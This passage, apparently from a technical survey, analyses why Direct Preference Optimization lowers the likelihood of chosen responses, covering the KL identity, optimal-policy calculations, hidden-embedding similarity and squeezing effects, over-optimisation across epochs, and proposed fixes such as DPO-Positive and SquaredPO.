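
Draw responses from the reference model and average their scaled log ratios. By the definition of the KL divergence,

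E_{y∼π_ref}[ β log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the training objective because it averages over the reference model's responses instead of the tuned model's. At the start of training, the two models are equal and both sides are zero. Once the models differ, the right side is negative, so the reference model's responses must have become less likely on average. In the two-token example with β = 1, the log ratios are 0.827 for aa and −0.560 for each of the other three responses, which average to −0.213.

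This argument applies to responses sampled from the reference model. To extend it to the chosen responses, Rafailov and colleagues point to the common practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses alone. If that model reproduces their distribution, they can be treated as samples from π_ref, so their average log ratio must be negative too. In that case, supervised fine-tuning has already made the chosen responses as likely as it can on average, and any further change to the model's distribution lowers their average log-likelihood.

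"From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" supports the argument with two pairs of training curves. For the Pythia model trained on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell when supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, while the gap between them grew. Without supervised fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the rewards of chosen responses stayed above zero. The second pair comes from contrastive preference learning on a task in which a robot picks objects from a bin. The rewards fell when training began with supervised learning and rose when it did not.

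The curves show that the starting point matters, as the argument predicts. They don't show that the KL divergence sets the size of the fall. Testing that would require estimating the divergence from fresh reference samples and comparing it with the fall. Supervised fine-tuning also has the simpler effect of leaving chosen tokens less room to rise. A token whose probability is already 0.99 can barely gain, while a rejected token's log-probability can keep falling without limit.

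### The identity does not depend on DPO

The proof does not use preferences, a Bellman equation or a reward, so it also applies to a model fine-tuned on legal contracts or a model with random noise added to its weights. The fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is therefore not evidence that DPO has learned a Q-function.

The identity also concerns only the average log ratio, so individual responses can change in the opposite direction. Suppose the reference model gives one chosen response a probability of 0.99 and tuning raises this to 0.995. The total probability of the remaining responses drops from 0.01 to 0.005. The average log ratio is 0.99 × 0.0050 − 0.01 × 0.693 ≈ −0.002, which is negative as required, even though the response that makes up 99% of the samples became more likely.

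Chosen responses are often not samples from the reference, because another model or a person wrote them. When they are samples from the reference, labellers have picked the better of two, which favours responses with high rewards. The optimal policy makes high-reward responses more likely, so we have to work out whether this selection is strong enough to outweigh the average fall.

### What the optimal policy predicts

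Take the two-token example again, and suppose that both responses in every pair come independently from the reference model, which gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25. Both are aa in 1/16 of pairs, and exactly one is aa in 6/16. In the mixed pairs labellers choose aa 80% of the time. The chosen response is therefore aa with probability 1/16 + 0.8 × 6/16 = 0.3625, and the rejected response is aa with probability 0.1375. With β = 1, the average log ratio at the optimum is

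0.3625 × 0.827 − 0.6375 × 0.560 ≈ −0.06 for chosen responses,

0.1375 × 0.827 − 0.8625 × 0.560 ≈ −0.37 for rejected ones.

The average of the two is −0.21, as the identity requires. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β, without multiplying the log ratios by β. In the last row, the reference model has first learned to reproduce the chosen responses exactly, as in the argument of Rafailov and colleagues.

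| Average log ratio at the optimum | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.55 |
| Rejected | −0.13 | −0.37 | −1.18 |
| All reference samples | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.86 |
| Chosen, with a reference fine-tuned on them | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.86 |

With the original reference, chosen responses become more likely when β is 2 and less likely when β is 1 or less. Fine-tuning on them first guarantees that they become less likely for every β, but when β is small this happens even without fine-tuning.

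A general formula follows if rewards vary little between the reference model's responses. Let μ be their average reward and Var the variance. The log ratio of a response at the optimum is r/β − log Z, and for small variance

log Z ≈ μ/β + Var/(2β²).

A labeller prefers a response with reward r to a random rival with probability of about 1/2 + (r − μ)/4. Chosen responses therefore include it 1 + (r − μ)/2 times as often as the reference model writes it, which raises their average reward from μ to μ + Var/2. Substituting this gives

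average log ratio of chosen responses ≈ Var/(2β) − Var/(2β²) = (Var/2β)(1 − 1/β).

For rejected responses, the average reward is μ − Var/2, and the average change in log-probability is −(Var/2β)(1 + 1/β). Chosen responses should become less likely whenever β is below 1. Developers usually set β well below 1, and recent experiments use values as low as 0.01. The formula for log Z is exact if the rewards are normally distributed, and otherwise it is an approximation that needs only a small variance. With β = 0.1 and a reward standard deviation of 0.3, chosen responses lose 4.05 in log-probability and rejected ones lose 4.95, so both drop steeply with a modest gap between them.

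Chosen responses become less likely because a labeller picking the better of two random responses selects only weakly for quality, while a small β makes the optimal policy select strongly. The better of two ordinary summaries is still fairly ordinary, so the optimal policy moves probability from both to the rare responses that are much better than either.

This is a better argument for an expected fall than the one from fine-tuning, because it uses the reward and applies even if the reference model was never trained on the chosen responses. It also requires more assumptions, namely that both responses come from the reference model, that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that training reaches the optimal policy.

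### The loss leaves the level open

The last of those conditions is the doubtful one. The DPO loss contains only the difference between two log ratios, so it is unchanged if both responses lose the same proportion of their probability. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state this as a lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the loss, so does any policy obtained by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt by a common factor and spreading the remaining probability over other responses in any way.

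*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the training pairs. If some response outside a pair has at least as high a reward as both responses in it, the optimum of this objective gives both at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their reference probability, whatever β is. Such a response very likely exists, because a pair is only two of countless possible texts. The two derivations therefore make different predictions about the chosen response's probability, and minimising the loss doesn't favour either.

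Whether chosen responses become less likely in practice depends on how gradient descent updates the network. A model with a separate adjustable score for each response to a prompt, and a softmax over the scores, would never show likelihood displacement if it were trained on one pair per prompt. Each step would raise the chosen score and lower the rejected score by equal amounts, so the log-probability of the chosen response would rise at a rate proportional to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is always positive.

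Kim and colleagues prove a related result for a single gradient step. A response gains probability if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts, and loses probability if it wins less often. At the start of training, the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, so a response that won its only comparison should gain probability. Their formula includes only the response's own gradient, as if no two responses shared parameters.

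In a language model, an update on one pair can also change the probability of other responses. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to updates for one pair affecting semantically related responses in other pairs. The KL identity holds in both experiments, so it can't explain the difference between them.

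### Similar responses

Spillover should be worst when the two responses in a pair resemble each other. Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance (few changes turn one response into the other) cause the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood. The two summaries in the salary example differ only in the offer ("38k" or "250k") and the job ("entry level" or "management"). Before the offer, their prefixes and tokens are identical, so the gradients cancel exactly. After it, the loss pushes the probability of shared words up in one context and down in a nearly identical one. Whether those words end up more or less likely depends on small differences between the contexts.

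Razin and colleagues propose a different measure of similarity, based on the hidden embedding, which is the vector that the network computes at each prefix just before its output layer. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors along the chosen response and H_l the sum along the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

The left-hand term measures how strongly the downward push on the rejected response carries over to the chosen one, and the right-hand term measures how strongly the upward push on the chosen response raises it. The score comes from analyzing gradient descent in a simplified model whose hidden embeddings are free parameters, with coefficients set to one after most were found to be positive in real models.

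To compare the measures, they ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by similarity, took 512 pairs from each of five levels of the ranking, and ran DPO separately on each group. In every model trained on UltraFeedback, the higher a group's CHES score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. In groups with low scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Ranking by edit distance showed no such pattern, and the chosen responses became more likely in nearly all groups. This counts against edit distance as a general explanation, although the test may be less informative about datasets in which each rejected answer is a lightly edited copy of the chosen one.

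They also found displacement when a model sees a single prompt and answers with a single token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one pair, such as "No" preferred to "Never". The table gives the probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
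|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and variants of "Sure" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as when Llama's probability shifts from "Yes" to "yes". They call it catastrophic when those responses are much worse, as when OLMo's shifts from "No" to "Yes".

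A small example shows how a chosen response can become less likely. The output layer has one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the hidden embedding. Suppose the vectors have two components, disagreement and emphasis, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, 2) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is chosen over "Never", a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1) because the two tokens have the same disagreement component. The logit of "No" changes by −1, that of "Never" by −2, and that of "Yes" by 0. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

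These experiments are a serious problem for the explanation from supervised fine-tuning. A one-token response has no later states, and Razin and colleagues found similar drops in base models without supervised fine-tuning. Displacement therefore doesn't require fine-tuning, but because they used only one prompt at a time, their results don't establish how much fine-tuning contributes in ordinary training.

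### The push on the rejected response

A second group of explanations focuses on the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland described the "squeezing effect" in 2024. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this effect to the updates that make rejected responses less likely, because those updates make the model's errors grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most.

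Under a softmax, pushing down a rejected token can also make the chosen token less likely. Lowering the rejected token's log-probability by gradient descent raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose the model gives the chosen and rejected tokens a probability of 0.05 each and a third token 0.90. A step of size 1 against the rejected token alone raises the third token's logit by 0.90 and the chosen token's by only 0.05. After renormalising, the third token has a probability of 0.97 and the chosen token 0.023, less than half its original value.

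If the chosen token were competing at the same prefix, its upward push would cancel this effect. But after the two responses diverge, the rejected response's tokens are at prefixes the chosen response never visits, so no such push cancels the effect there. The change then carries over to similar prefixes in the chosen response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, finds that squeezing occurs when the model already ranks the rejected response clearly below the chosen one. The DPO weight on such a pair is small, but often not small enough to suppress the rejected response's gradient.

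Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that rejected responses dominate the loss itself. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π(y_l), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. They plot the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. In their plot, the loss is lowest where the rejected probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen probability.

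The plot illustrates well what the loss leaves open, but the factor 1/π(y_l) is less of a concern than it looks. Training adjusts logits, and the derivative of a token's probability with respect to its logit is π(1 − π). Multiplying by 1/π gives the derivative of the log-probability, 1 − π, which never exceeds 1. This derivative is still much smaller for a token near certainty than for an unlikely one. It is 0.01 for a chosen token at 0.99 and 0.995 for a rejected token at 0.005. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, the optimiser can therefore mostly lower the probability of the rejected ones. This may explain the two curves of Rafailov and colleagues as well as the KL argument does.

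Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this account in *ACPO*, where they trained vision-language models on about 320,000 response pairs. The two responses to an image often share correct object names, so penalising the rejected response also penalises correct words in the chosen one. Their method multiplies only the rejected response's implicit reward by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that shrinks once the pair has reached a target margin. With this change, the chosen responses' implicit reward stopped falling. This is fairly direct evidence that the rejected term drives the fall, at least in their data, which are proprietary.

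### Telling an expected fall from a harmful one

Chosen responses can become less likely either because the model is approaching the optimal policy or because it is getting worse. The KL identity holds in both cases, with its right side growing as the model deteriorates, so distinguishing them requires other observations.

The most direct is the quality of what the tuned model writes. The optimal policy's penalised score is at least as high as the reference model's, which pays no penalty, so

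E_{π*}[r] ≥ E_ref[r] + β KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

The tuned model is not at the optimum if its average reward, by the labellers' standard, is below the reference model's, regardless of how its likelihood curves look.

Razin and colleagues ran an experiment that fails this check. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two responses from each model to each unsafe prompt. A judge model marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. DPO training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If every refusal has a higher reward than every non-refusal, the optimal policy must refuse more often than the reference model does, even if some particular refusals become less likely. The expected fall in the likelihood of chosen responses therefore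 doesn't explain this drop. The pairs came from the reference model, so the data met one of the main conditions of the calculation above. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and spillover between similar responses should be strongest in such pairs.

The persistence of the decline is weaker evidence. Pipano and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs with β = 0.01. Of the chosen responses that had become less likely after the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. The loss would produce this pattern even if the model had not run past its optimum. At β = 0.01, a gap of 100 between two log ratios represents a reward difference of only 1, so training has to push the responses very far apart. With a single label per pair, the loss also has no finite minimum. The pattern was much weaker with a much smaller Qwen model and the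 UltraFeedback data, where only 35.57% kept falling for all four epochs.

Their win rates are more informative. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the starting model's. The table includes their own method, SquaredPO.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one epoch, the probability of many chosen responses had already fallen a lot, but DPO's summaries were about as good as the starting model's or slightly better. After four epochs, they were clearly worse. The likelihood of chosen responses fell throughout, so it could not have shown when the summaries began to get worse.

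This looks like the over-optimisation that Rafailov and colleagues suspected in wide beam searches, except that it comes from longer training instead of wider search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it consistently for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the result as an inverted U, with quality rising and then falling. Plotting quality against the KL divergence from the reference model therefore gives a better stopping rule than watching the likelihood of the chosen responses, since that likelihood is expected to fall before quality peaks and its fall is harmful after the peak.

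When both responses come from the reference, the size of the fall gives a rough check on whether the optimal policy explains it. By the small-variance formulas, the chosen and rejected log ratios differ by Var/β and average −Var/(2β²), so the average fall should be about the gap between them divided by 2β. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the two log-probabilities should fall by about 5 on average. A fall of 50 would be hard to attribute to the optimal policy.

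Where the lost probability went also matters but is harder to measure. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many studies, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. They could label displacement as benign or catastrophic only when responses fell into obvious categories, such as yes and no, or refusal and compliance.

### What the fixes imply

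Several methods change the loss to prevent the fall. The simplest adds a supervised term that raises the likelihood of chosen responses. Cho and colleagues point out that this term's weight stays constant while the DPO weight shrinks as the model learns to order the pairs. With a common setting of β = 0.1 and a supervised weight of 1, the supervised term contributes at least ten times as much to the chosen response's gradient as the DPO term does. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response is less likely under the tuned model than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues propose replacing the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the tuned and reference models' probabilities, where λ is the tuned model's share. If the loss decreases at every step, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its probability under the reference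 model.

If the optimal policy requires the probability of some chosen responses to fall, these methods have a different target. In the two-token example with β = 1, about 64% of the chosen responses are not aa. They were chosen over a response that was no better, or over aa because of labelling noise, and the optimal policy lowers the probability of each to 4/7 of its reference value. DPO-Positive penalises this reduction. The mixture loss goes further, because for a single pair its minimiser gives the chosen response a probability of 1. These methods can still produce better models, since real training may be far from the optimal policy, but their success would not show that the fall was always a mistake.

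SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, replaces the KL divergence penalty with one for which their second objective no longer forces the responses in a pair to lose probability. The result is DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to β π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x), so the restraint tightens as a response loses probability. Only 4.21% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling through the fourth, compared with 99.63% for DPO. After one epoch, though, the two methods scored almost the same on the general benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% and 29.6%) and MT-Bench (7.924 and 7.925). SquaredPO's win rates against the starting model also stayed within about a point of 50%, so it avoided the later damage without noticeably improving the summaries.

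Some fixes change the training data and leave the loss and its derivation as they are. Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates rose by more than they did when a supervised term was added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also raised the likelihood of the chosen responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering discards information that similar pairs may still contain. For those pairs, they make small random changes to the weights, check which changes raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, and combine the changes that pass. They report higher length-adjusted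 win rates, and changes in the pairs' likelihoods consistent with less displacement.

The results with filtered data are the hardest to explain with the KL argument. Filtering changed the outcome from losing refusals to gaining them, even though the loss and starting model were the same and the pairs were still sampled from that model. The identity guarantees that samples from the reference model would lose probability on average in both runs.
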